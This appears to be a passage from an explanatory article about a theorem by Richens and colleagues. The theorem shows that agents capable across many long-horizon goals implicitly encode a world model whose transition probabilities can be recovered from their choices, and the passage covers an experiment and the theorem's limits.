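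For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.71 for goals of two steps, which is too high to be useful. It falls to 0.10 at 51 steps and 0.05 at 201. For an agent half as likely to succeed as a perfect one, the limit at 51 steps is 0.14.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet on 70 per cent of presses, and the agent must commit to getting either "at most k pellets" or "more than k pellets" from 50 presses. If k is 10, a capable agent chooses "more than k", and if k is 45, it chooses "at most k". It switches at about k = 35, and dividing 35 by 50 gives the lever's probability, 0.7. The agent may never have represented that probability explicitly, but it needed equivalent information to choose well.

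Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, the recovered model's average error was low, and it fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to agents that can handle a wide range of long tasks. If an agent trained by Q-learning meets the conditions, its choices encode a forward model, so the term "model-free" accurately describes only how it was trained.

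This does not make every model-free agent model-based. A second theorem proves that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, even perfect choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. An agent can choose the better of two levers knowing only which one is better. The main theorem also does not apply to an agent trained for a single reward, like those in the LoCA test, or to a rat that has only ever pressed a lever when hungry. Such agents may have learned a forward model, but their success at one task does not prove it.

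The theorem also does not prove that an agent uses the model to plan, as Richens and colleagues make clear. The proof uses the agent's choices on a small set of goals, and an agent could handle all of these and still fail at others. Someone who recovered the transition probabilities from its choices could then plan a route to a goal that the agent cannot reach.
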